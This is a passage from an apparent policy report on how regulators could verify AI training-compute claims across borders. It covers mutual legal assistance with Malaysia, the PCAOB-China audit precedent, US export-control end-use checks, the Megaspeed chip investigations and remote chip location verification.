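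The Singapore subsidiary would have an even weaker constitutional case. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico from a search by American agents. A foreign company that rents machines in Malaysia and does no business in America would probably not be protected either. The operator is American and could still invoke its own rights.

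Customers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, because competitors can infer from the size of a cluster how ambitious a developer's next model is. An investigator can reduce this risk by limiting the request to one customer, one site and 60 days, and by not asking for prices. It's harder to promise that nobody else will see the answer, because the Commission's rules may give the developer's lawyers access to the file. But the developer already knows how many chips it used, so the operator's main worry is probably that the developer will find out who disclosed the number.

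Operators also worry that customers will leave for competitors that ask fewer questions. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that under a blanket ban on Chinese cloud access, American companies would lose market share while Chinese customers developed their own computing power or rented it elsewhere. This argument is stronger against a ban than against record-keeping, which burdens honest customers very little. However, customers with something to hide are the ones who would pay to move. Heim and colleagues therefore think that oversight through cloud companies depends on many countries adopting it.

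The November rule partly solves this problem because it covers operators based on the chips they use, so a British or Malaysian operator with Nvidia hardware needs a license just as an American one does. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens to impose import restrictions and stricter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. But a developer could still move its work to Chinese-made chips, or to a data center run by its own corporate group, whose bills would not be independent evidence.

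Host states may object even when the operator doesn't. Malaysia could reasonably object to an American court deciding what happens to records about a building in Malaysia, and threatening import restrictions is unlikely to make it more cooperative. The EU's own Data Act makes it hard for the EU to dismiss this complaint. Heim and colleagues warn that foreign governments may become less willing to buy American cloud services if the providers also report to American regulators.

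The investigator can avoid much of this friction by asking the operator's American headquarters only for records made there, such as bills. The power meters, network equipment and machines are in Malaysia, as are the engineers who could explain an odd reading, so the Commission would do better to ask the Malaysian government for help with these.

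## Asking the host state for legal assistance

In the fictional case, Malaysia can collect evidence that the EU can't. Its courts can order the American operator's local staff to produce records, and its police can enter the data hall. It can also compel the Malaysian company that owns the building to hand over its meter readings and visitor logs. States normally use such powers to gather evidence for each other through mutual legal assistance, but that procedure is for criminal cases, and understating training compute is usually not a crime.

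### A request from start to finish

The European Commission doesn't prosecute crimes, so a national prosecutor would have to make the request. Suppose the developer's Amsterdam office forged a supplier's invoice to disguise the rent for the Malaysian chips, and a Dutch prosecutor opened a case. The prosecutor would send the request to the Dutch justice ministry, the country's central authority (the office that sends and receives such requests). The ministry would pass it through diplomatic channels to Malaysia's central authority, the Attorney General.

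Malaysia has assistance treaties with several countries, including the United States. Under its Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters Act 2002, it can also help a country with which it has no treaty, but a minister must first issue a special direction.

The request has to identify the suspects, describe what they did, quote the law they may have broken and explain how each record would help to prove the offense. Central authorities tend to reject requests that look like fishing expeditions, such as one for every Chinese customer's records. A better request would cover one tenant's contract, bills and network records for 60 days, and the building's meter readings for the same period.

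The Attorney General then checks for dual criminality, which means that the conduct would also have been a crime in Malaysia, though not necessarily under the same name. An invoice made to look as if it came from another company should pass easily. The developer's signed statement that no other site took part in the training would be harder, because it is a genuine document that contains a lie. Dutch law can treat such a statement as forgery if its purpose was to serve as evidence, but the forgery rules in Malaysia's Penal Code mainly cover documents that misrepresent who made them. The statement would probably have to fit another Malaysian offense, such as cheating, which requires that the lie deceived someone into doing something harmful.

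If Malaysia approves the request, its officials carry it out under Malaysian law. They would ask a court to order the operator and the building owner to produce the records. The Dutch prosecutor couldn't direct this work and could attend only if Malaysia agreed. The request should therefore explain what a Dutch court will need, such as a signed statement from an engineer on how the meters record power.

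Malaysia also requires the requesting state to promise that it will use the evidence only for the criminal matter in the request, unless the Attorney General consents to another use. The prosecutor therefore couldn't forward the bills to the European Commission without that consent. EU law is less of an obstacle. In a cartel case against the Italian pipe maker Dalmine, the EU's courts let the Commission use statements that Italian prosecutors had taken in a criminal investigation. The prosecutor should ask for Malaysia's consent in the first request, because a second could take just as long.

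Malaysia can refuse if the offense is political or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. It can also refuse if the records aren't important enough, or if the requesting state could reasonably get them elsewhere. It might tell the prosecutor to get the bills from the operator's American headquarters, but the building's meter readings would be hard to get outside Malaysia.

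Politics can matter as much as the legal grounds. In 2016 Malaysia refused to help Switzerland investigate money missing from 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund, saying the request could interfere with its own inquiry. The scandal involved the prime minister at the time, and Malaysia began to cooperate after he lost the 2018 election. A request about a rented cluster is much less politically sensitive, but a government that has courted data-center investors will still consider how those investors would react to a disclosure.

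### How long it takes

In 2014 a Council of Europe committee on cybercrime found that replies to requests for assistance usually took six to 24 months, and that investigators abandoned many cases as a result. A review group appointed by President Barack Obama estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a request. The US Justice Department said at about the same time that, over a decade, foreign requests had risen by nearly 60% and foreign requests for computer records had risen tenfold.

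These figures are old, and they describe countries that handle many requests, so they are only a rough guide to Malaysia. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, so even a two-year wait would leave enough time. By then the operator will probably still have its bills, but it may have deleted its network records. Before drafting the full request, the prosecutor should ask Malaysia to have the records preserved.

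### When a false report becomes a crime

Under the AI Act, a false compute claim leads to an administrative fine. Some assistance treaties cover administrative authorities, but on narrow terms. A 2003 agreement between the EU and the United States lets national administrative authorities ask for help if they are investigating with a view to prosecution or referral to prosecutors. It excludes cases in which they expect neither. EU countries go further and help one another with some administrative penalties that a criminal court can review. Malaysia is not a party to either arrangement.

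The European Court of Human Rights treats some heavy administrative fines as criminal, as it did in 2011 with an Italian antitrust fine. But it does so to give the accused company a fair hearing, and Malaysia's Attorney General would still ask whether the conduct was a crime under Malaysian law.

The developer's other conduct may bring the treaties in:

| What the developer did | Possible crime | Chance of Malaysian help |
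|---|---|---|
| Gave the Commission too low a compute total | Usually none | Very low |
| Signed a false statement about its training sites | Forgery in the Netherlands | Uncertain, because Malaysia defines forgery differently |
| Forged an invoice to hide the rental | Forgery | Good |
| Lied to investors about the model's legal status to raise money | Fraud | Good |
| Obtained controlled chips through a false customer name | Export offense or fraud in the United States | Depends on the exact conduct |

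Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips, so if somebody had smuggled such chips out of Malaysia, American prosecutors could point to a similar Malaysian offense. But Malaysia doesn't appear to have an equivalent of the American rule of November 2026, which requires a license to rent out chips that stay in Malaysia if the tenant is Chinese-owned. In a rental case, American prosecutors might do better to show that the tenant lied to the operator about its ownership, because Malaysia also punishes fraud.

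A prosecutor can't invent a fraud case to help a regulator. If the developer only understated its compute, there may be no criminal case to open, and Malaysia would have good reason to refuse a request that alleged forgery as a pretext.

### Letters rogatory

A letter rogatory is a court's request that a court in another country obtain evidence. It doesn't require a treaty or a crime, but it does require a court case, and a Commission investigation isn't one. A private lawsuit would qualify. For example, a European customer could sue the developer for misrepresenting the model's legal status, and the judge could ask Malaysia's High Court for the operator's bills.

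A court that receives a letter rogatory, which is a formal request for help from a foreign court, helps mainly out of courtesy. The US State Department warns that these requests can take a year or more. The Hague Evidence Convention sets up a more orderly procedure. Singapore has joined the Convention, but Malaysia has not.

Regulators can't safely use somebody else's lawsuit to get evidence from abroad. In the 1970s American power companies sued the reactor maker Westinghouse for failing to deliver uranium. Westinghouse blamed an international cartel, and an American court asked the English courts for evidence from the mining company Rio Tinto-Zinc. When the witnesses refused to answer for fear of incriminating themselves, the US Justice Department stepped in to compel their testimony for its own antitrust inquiry.

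The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to enforce the letters. The British government had objected that the antitrust inquiry infringed its sovereignty, and the judges wouldn't let a request made for a civil case be used to gather evidence for that inquiry. They also objected to demands for broad classes of documents. Malaysian courts don't have to follow English decisions, but they often find them persuasive. A regulator that encouraged a customer to sue just to get the logs would invite the same objections.

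### What the UN cybercrime convention would add

Besides hacking, the UN Convention against Cybercrime covers the sharing of electronic evidence of "serious crimes", as stated in its full title (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The convention defines these as crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Dutch forgery qualifies because its maximum is six years, but an offence punishable only by an administrative fine does not.

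The convention's most useful addition for a prosecutor with a qualifying case is speed. It creates a network of contact points that operate day and night, as CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* explains. A state can ask another to have electronic data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a full request. Dual criminality is generally not a condition for preservation, although a state may sometimes refuse if it expects the later request to fail that test. Early preservation could save network records that would otherwise be lost while lawyers compared the two states' forgery laws.

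The UN Convention against Cybercrime takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. A year later, a Russian prosecutor put the number of signatories at 95, according to *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026) in Sputnik Việt Nam, a Russian state outlet. Signing doesn't bind a state to provide evidence, and far fewer states appear to have ratified the convention. Azerbaijan ratified it in April 2026. Vietnam has declared that the convention's provisions don't apply directly in its law, so its authorities would need national legislation to carry them out.

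Governments also still disagree about how to run the convention. In January 2026 they failed to agree on rules of procedure for its future meetings, mainly because of a dispute over the role of civil society, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* Another UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as an opening for Russia's efforts to control information. Russia originally wanted the convention to cover "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. A protocol covering such offences would not help compute investigations and could make democratic states more reluctant to join.

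### Agreements between regulators

Regulators can agree to help one another directly, without using criminal law. Securities regulators have the best-developed arrangement, a 2002 memorandum under which more than 120 authorities obtain bank, brokerage and ownership records for each other. An authority can't refuse a request merely because the conduct would be legal in its own country, and the requesting authority can use the records to impose administrative penalties. The securities regulators of Malaysia, Singapore and China have signed the memorandum.

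No comparable network exists for training compute. In November 2024 the EU and Singapore agreed to exchange information on AI safety and cooperate on testing, but the agreement doesn't oblige Singapore to demand a company's records. A regulator can share only what its own law lets it collect. Malaysia's communications regulator, for example, licenses cloud companies and can request information for its own work, which doesn't include checking a European compute threshold.

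### How American inspectors reached Chinese audit papers

The strongest precedent for regulatory access in China comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator created in 2002, inspects the firms, both American and foreign, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors read the working papers in which auditors record the evidence they checked.

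For years, China would not let inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) examine audit papers. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) reports that Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the papers first and would allow access only under a cooperation agreement. The board had met similar demands elsewhere and had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities, but it negotiated with China for more than a decade without success.

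In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which put pressure on companies whose auditors the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board couldn't inspect. If a foreign government obstructed inspections for three consecutive years, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have to ban trading in those companies. In December 2021 the board formally found that China was obstructing inspections. About 200 companies based in China faced delisting, according to the National Law Review (2022).

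China gave way in stages. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) reports that the board opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong firms in March 2022, and that China's securities regulator began helping with the board's document requests in April. On 26 August the two sides signed a protocol with three main conditions: the board would choose which firms and audits to examine without consulting Chinese authorities, its inspectors would see complete working papers and keep whatever they needed, and they could interview anyone involved in the audits.

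The board then tested the deal before lifting the threat. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC Hong Kong. They examined eight audits, deliberately including those of large state-owned companies and other clients whose papers China had previously withheld. The Chinese authorities met both of the board's deadlines for transferring documents, and in December 2022 the board withdrew its finding of obstruction. Chinese officials still arranged for witnesses to appear and transferred the documents, but the board said they withheld and redacted nothing.

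In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. The auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions, though this did not mean that the companies' accounts were false. The results were typical of first inspections in other countries, but nobody outside China could have known that before inspectors could read the audit papers.

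Congress had meanwhile cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two, and the inspections have continued. *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* (Ho, 2026) reports that the board revoked a Hong Kong audit firm's registration in July 2026 over violations in six audits. The board's chairman watched inspections in Shanghai in October, according to *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (China Economic Review, 2026). *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (Caixin, 2026) calls this the first visit to mainland China by a head of the board since the agreement.

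American officials are nevertheless becoming suspicious. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the SEC's chair told senators in February 2026 that new board members would examine whether China was gaming the agreement. One possible weak point is the choice of auditor. In the speech *Financial Statement Auditors*, a PCAOB board member said that about 70 companies from mainland China had listed in the United States so far in 2025, and that most used auditors outside China. The board can inspect those auditors too, but it's harder to judge an audit when the auditor is far from the company's factories and staff.

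### What compute investigators lack

The audit deal shows that China will let foreign officials examine sensitive records if refusing costs enough. It doesn't follow that the same approach would open a data center in Malaysia:

| What helped the audit inspectors | Position of a compute investigator |
|---|---|
| A trading ban threatened about 200 companies at once | The Commission acts against one provider at a time |
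| The state that refused access was home to the companies that would suffer | Malaysia could refuse, while a Chinese developer would suffer |
| Auditors had registered with the board and accepted its inspections | The operator has accepted no duty to the Commission |
| Auditors everywhere keep similar working papers | The industry has no standard set of compute records |
| More than 50 foreign jurisdictions already allowed inspections | No network of compute inspections exists |

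The second row describes the most serious problem. China had to choose between protecting the audit papers and protecting its companies' access to American investors. Malaysia would face no such choice if the EU threatened to remove the developer's model from the European market, because a Chinese model's lost sales there would cost Malaysia almost nothing.

The EU could instead make developers responsible for securing access. It could require a compute audit for models near the threshold, wherever they were trained, by an auditor who agreed to let the Commission inspect the working papers. A developer that trained in a country that refused to allow such inspections could not sell the model in Europe. Like the American law, this would affect every developer using that country, so host states that wanted their business would have a reason to cooperate. It would need new legislation, and it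 would be harsh on honest developers whose host state stopped allowing inspections after the training.

### Inspection rights agreed in advance

Some researchers want governments to settle inspection rights by treaty before anyone suspects a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version that could start with little new technology. States would declare their AI chips and the chips' locations. International inspectors would visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

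Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through their supply chain than search for secret data centers, because only a few companies make advanced chips and a developer can spread a training run over many buildings. They warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips each could together do a large run, so inspectors may need to monitor fairly small sites. The 2,000 chips in the fictional case might fall below a limit designed for giant data centers.

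Counting chips doesn't show what they computed. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data center keep a register of its work and show that too few chip-hours are unexplained for a forbidden training run. The Malaysian cluster supplied 2.88 million chip-hours. The developer needed another 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the EU threshold, which takes about 1.2 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. Inspectors could therefore clear the site if they confirmed that the other 1.7 million chip-hours went to other work. A cautious inspector who assumed that the chips could run at full speed in 16-bit format would want an explanation for 2.4 million, about five-sixths of the total.

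A false register could supply those explanations, so somebody has to check the entries. One method is to repeat small parts of the declared work and compare the results. If the developer said that the Malaysian chips had run failed experiments, it would have to provide code and data that reproduced them. It wouldn't want to give these to a foreign government, so the check would take place in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak them, but no such data center exists yet.

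*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, each of which could expose a violation even if the others failed. One uses security features inside the chips to log their activity. Two use separate devices, which either intercept the data that chips exchange or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These three could start with relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

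They also separate checking declared work from finding undeclared work. In the fictional case, the developer's home logs might be accurate, and the violation would be its failure to declare the other cluster. A device that verified every operation on the 4,000 Chinese chips wouldn't reveal that cluster, but a register of chips in Malaysia might.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that states couldn't verify compliance with rules on data-center computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. The plan requires special verification hardware inside the data centers and a shared data center that all sides have checked. The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including rapid improvements in algorithms and efficient training across many sites. Those assumptions make its optimism about the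 technology more convincing, but they don't show how a government could persuade its rivals to install the hardware.

All three proposals are designed to catch a government that is trying to cheat. The Commission's problem is easier, because the suspect is a company and the operator has little reason to lie. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace advanced technology. An agreement that let EU and Malaysian officials jointly count chips and copy bills and meter readings would therefore be worth having long before the special hardware is ready. But Malaysia would have to sign it, since an agreement between only the United States and China would give nobody a right to enter a Malaysian data center. Cameras and sensors installed now also could not measure a training run that finished last year.

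### What to ask Malaysia for

Without an agreement, the Commission could still write to the Malaysian government. It should ask the government to help preserve the meter readings and network records, and to confirm simple facts, such as whether the data hall was operating and drawing heavy power during the 60 days. Malaysia has no duty to answer, but it may be willing to because these facts reveal little about other tenants and nothing about the model. The Commission should also ask Malaysia to keep the letter confidential, since the operator might otherwise warn its customer.

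If the Commission found signs of forgery or fraud, it could report them to a national prosecutor, who could seek a Malaysian court order for the records. An order would also suit a cautious building owner or operator, because a company that obeys a local court is in a much better position if its customer sues for breach of confidence. If China had issued a notice about the case, it might still retaliate against the company under Decree No. 835.

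Even if the host state cooperates fully, the evidence might not settle the compute claim. Visitor logs might show that the developer's engineers came to install the chips, but neither the logs nor the meter readings can link the work to the declared model. The prosecutor should give the network records top priority, since they might show regular transfers to the developer's cluster in China.

The Commission has little to offer Malaysia in return, or to threaten it with. The United States has much more leverage because Malaysia's data centers depend on American chips, and American officials can ask for end-use checks to see where those chips are.

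## Checking the hardware on site through export controls

American officials can sometimes get into foreign data centers that European officials can't, because US export controls apply to advanced AI chips even after they leave the United States. An operator that wants more chips has a good reason to let the officials in. These visits are usually end-use checks, in which an exporting state's officials confirm where exported goods are and who uses them. The checks are meant to catch smuggling, so a compute investigator can learn from them how many chips a site holds, but much less about what the chips trained.

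### How American control follows a chip

American export rules can apply to a chip throughout its life. The law firm Morgan Lewis' guide *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that a company may need a license to send a chip on to a third country or to transfer it within the same country. The rules also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, even if they never enter the United States. This matters for Nvidia, whose chips are mostly made in Taiwan.

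Companies that have never exported anything can also violate export controls. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use or service a controlled item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. "Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability of a violation. In July 2025 an exporter settled for $140 million in a case that rested on this broader definition.

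Other governments have disputed the legal theory. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and Washington dropped the measures within months. The objection is serious, but it is of little help to a data-center operator that depends on Nvidia, because an operator that defies Washington may lose its next shipment even if it wins the legal argument.

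The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, can require reports, outside audits, customer screening and access for visitors as conditions of a license. For some chip sales to China, it made approval depend on the recipients screening their own customers, so that unauthorized users could not reach the chips remotely. The administration promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" when it authorized sales to certain Middle Eastern countries.

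*Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, describes two sites that work under such arrangements. One is the supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university, whose monitoring system follows directly from its license conditions. The other belongs to the Abu Dhabi company G42. The firm is the outside security consultant at KAUST, with the Commerce Department's approval, and it discloses this interest while recommending that more sites have such consultants. It also concedes that both projects had support from heads of state and individually negotiated conditions, which an ordinary rented cluster wouldn't have.

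A license condition could also require operators to keep monthly chip-hour records, but it would bind only operators that need a license and would come too late for a training run that had already finished.

### The rules in force since November 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which rationed advanced chips worldwide. Large American cloud companies and certain allies could obtain far more computing power than other countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it later. As of February 2026 it had not yet repealed it, according to Morgan Lewis.

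Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that on 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. That covered purchases by foreign subsidiaries but not rentals.

The rule of 19 November 2026 added the license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese-owned customers. According to Morrison Foerster, it also restored earlier license requirements for sending chips to countries that raise security or missile concerns or are under American arms embargoes, and added one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The stated reason for adding these five was the risk of diversion. Buyers and users with American parent companies can qualify for an exclusion from the five-country requirement, but the exporter must report those transactions.

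For a site in Malaysia, the rules now work roughly like this:

| Who receives or uses the chips | License needed? |
|---|---|
| American-owned operator with no Chinese-owned customers | Usually not, but the exporter must report |
| Malaysian-owned operator with no Chinese-owned customers | Yes |
| Any operator providing significant computing power to a Chinese-owned customer | Yes |
| Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary, buying chips for itself | Yes |

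The US government should therefore soon have much better records of chips in Southeast Asia than it had when the fictional developer trained its model. The older records may be sparse. Under guidance from 2025, exporters were supposed to look more closely at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. The developer's 2,000 rented chips would draw about 3 megawatts, including cooling, so a small site built just for them would not have called for that extra scrutiny.

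### What happens during a check

BIS makes some checks before granting a license, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and others after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived and stayed there. An export control officer from an American embassy may carry out the check, or agents may fly in from the United States. Local officials often accompany them.

For a chip shipment, the visitors would compare the exporter's list of serial numbers with the labels on the servers. Most servers of this type hold eight chips, so the fictional cluster has about 250 servers, which two people could check in a day or two. At a larger site, they can check a random sample. If 5% of the servers on the list are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing server.

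The visitors should choose the sample from the shipping list and then ask to see those machines, because a sample picked from the racks can't include a missing server. They should also switch some machines on, because a label proves little. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used non-working dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

American officials need the host state's permission to check hardware on site. The Lotus rule on enforcement applies to them as it does to EU officials, and a license condition can bind an operator in Malaysia but not the Malaysian government. Host states often agree, partly because local companies can lose their supply of hardware if the state refuses.

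China allows checks under a 2004 understanding between the two commerce ministries, and the Chinese ministry arranges each visit. Delays were common, so in October 2022 BIS set deadlines. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List, which can cut off most supplies. China soon let a number of checks go ahead, and in December 2022 BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. China also gave way in the audit dispute once its own companies faced the consequences.

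Such a visit would be unlikely to help with the fictional developer's 4,000 home chips. If they were Chinese-made, there would be no American shipment to check. If they were smuggled Nvidia chips, the Chinese ministry would have to arrange a visit that showed evidence of the smuggling.

The agency also has very few people for this work. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one of them, based in Singapore, covered Southeast Asia and Australia. At one visit a week, that officer would need more than a year and a half to see the region's 85 large data centers, and would have no time to check aircraft parts, machine tools or anything else on the control list.

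### What a chip count proves

A count of chips gives an upper limit on training compute, but only once the investigator knows how long the chips were available. Suppose the shipping records show that the 2,000 chips reached Malaysia 184 days before the developer released its model. At full speed in a 16-bit format they could have done:

2,000 × 10^15 × 184 × 86,400 ≈ 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about three times the upper limit from the operator's bill, because the bill covers only the 60 days of the rental. The count is weaker evidence of the same kind and is useful mainly when there is no bill.

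A small chip count can rule out a site, just as a small bill can. Supplying the missing 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 184 days would take at least about 107 chips at 16-bit precision, or about 53 at 8-bit. An inspector who found 40 chips, and shipping records that never showed more, could safely look elsewhere.

A large chip count shows only that the site had the capacity for a large training run. The inspector can also check the network, since a large run needs fast links between servers, and slow links would support a claim that the machines did small separate jobs. But a server's label doesn't show who rented it last spring. In the fictional example, the chips would be working for another customer by the time of the visit, and the inspector would find all 2,000 where the records put them. That would satisfy the export control check but rule out very little about the compute claim.

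The Commission would also have to rely on the US government to share the results. American law keeps license files and enforcement records from the public unless the commerce secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The Commission should ask only how many chips went to the operator's Malaysian site, of what type, and when. BIS might be willing to answer because it is now also interested in a Chinese-owned tenant there.

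### The Megaspeed investigations

The best-documented attempt to trace a large stock of AI chips across several countries concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company linked to the Malaysian firm Speedmatrix. The central allegation is that restricted Nvidia chips it obtained for Southeast Asia ended up in China. As of early December 2026, no authority had publicly established this, and none appeared to have charged the company.

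The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, American agents and Singaporean law-enforcement officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement does not give the number of chips the agents looked for or found.

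The Taiwanese news article *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) summarizes American reports that the Commerce investigation stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. The Commerce and Justice departments said they were correcting "inaccurate information" but didn't specify which reports they meant. Their chronology has no dated event after June 2025, so it doesn't show whether the investigation paused.

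Megaspeed says that its business is "legitimate and lawful" and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). It also says that it cooperated with the American inspections. The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that Megaspeed had resisted when Nvidia wanted to examine certain units, some of them still in boxes. Both accounts could be true, since a company can admit government agents and still turn away its supplier. But Jensen Huang is hardly a neutral witness, because he has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), and Nvidia's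 compliance is also under scrutiny.

News organizations have also reported American suspicions that Alice Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence. The spying allegations, which Reuters could not verify and Beijing rejects, do not help determine the number of chips.

Even the size of Megaspeed's stock is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts the company's reported purchases since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, including more than 136,000 chips. International Business Times' *Reuters* (2026) gives a Reuters figure of $13.3 billion for recorded contracts, which may include hardware that never arrived. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the 2025 cut-off. A "no sell" list binds Nvidia, but server makers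 and resellers may still have stock or old orders to deliver.

Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang (*Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, carried by Free Malaysia Today, 2026). If the report is right, restricted chips reached that site, but investigators would need matching serial numbers to show that they came from Megaspeed's stock.

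CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its export compliance. A census is the right idea, but the company under investigation is paying for this one. It will be convincing only if the firm starts from the delivery records of Nvidia and the server makers, accounts for every serial number and lets the authorities repeat part of the count. It also has to be very accurate, because the fictional developer's 2,000 chips would be about 1.5% of 136,000, and a census that found 98.5% of the stock could miss them all. If all 136,000 were like the fictional chips and ran at 40% utilization, they could do 10^25 FLOP in about 51 hours.

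Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang committed offenses, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. It has also charged an executive over questionable purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The charge alone does not establish guilt or show what Megaspeed has in stock.

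Malaysia got involved in the case late. On 10 November 2026 its trade minister said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later the ministry said that it had not cleared either company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country and, if so, whether they had left lawfully. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that the ministry also described any verification visits to data centers where Speedmatrix is a tenant as part of its regular monitoring. The prime minister said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out through Malaysia.

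| State | What it could do | What it could not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ask Nvidia for sales records; restrict supply; prosecute export offenses | Inspect premises or question people in Singapore or Malaysia without consent |
| Singapore | Question company officers; investigate false declarations | Obtain American sales records; inspect servers in Malaysia |
| Malaysia | Visit data centers; check customs records | Obtain the American and Singaporean files; learn the end users from routine filings, since data centers need not disclose them |

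Cooperation was patchy. Singapore complained that it had "received limited information or assistance" from American authorities in its 2025 investigation, even though the two countries had carried out the June check together. In November 2026, about 17 months after that check, Malaysia's prime minister said that neither country had sent a formal request. The Americans were investigating sales, the Singaporeans declarations and the Malaysians, eventually, exports. All three inquiries could easily have missed a chip that moved through all three countries.

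None of the three has publicly asked which models Megaspeed's chips trained. Even with a complete count of the chips, a compute investigator would not know who the tenants were or how many chip-hours each one used.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

An end-use check shows only where chips are at the time of the visit, and an operator can move them the following week. A location check can cover some of the time between visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 100 kilometers of distance. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometers, a range that includes Kuala Lumpur but not China.

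A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network can make a nearby chip look distant. The method also fails if somebody extracts the chip's key, since a computer in Malaysia could then answer in place of a chip in Shanghai.

American law does not appear to require any of this yet. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025 to make location verification compulsory for advanced chips, but it does not seem to have become law. Nvidia offers its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang described to the Senate committee as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. Smugglers would presumably refuse it, and Huang added that some customers or countries might not accept it, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*, a Newsweek report.

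Nvidia has long opposed compulsory controls built into its hardware. In August 2025 it argued that back doors and remote "kill switches" would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. This argument is strong against a switch that can turn off somebody else's data center, but weaker against a chip that does no more than reply to a signed query. That is presumably why Nvidia was willing to build a voluntary version.

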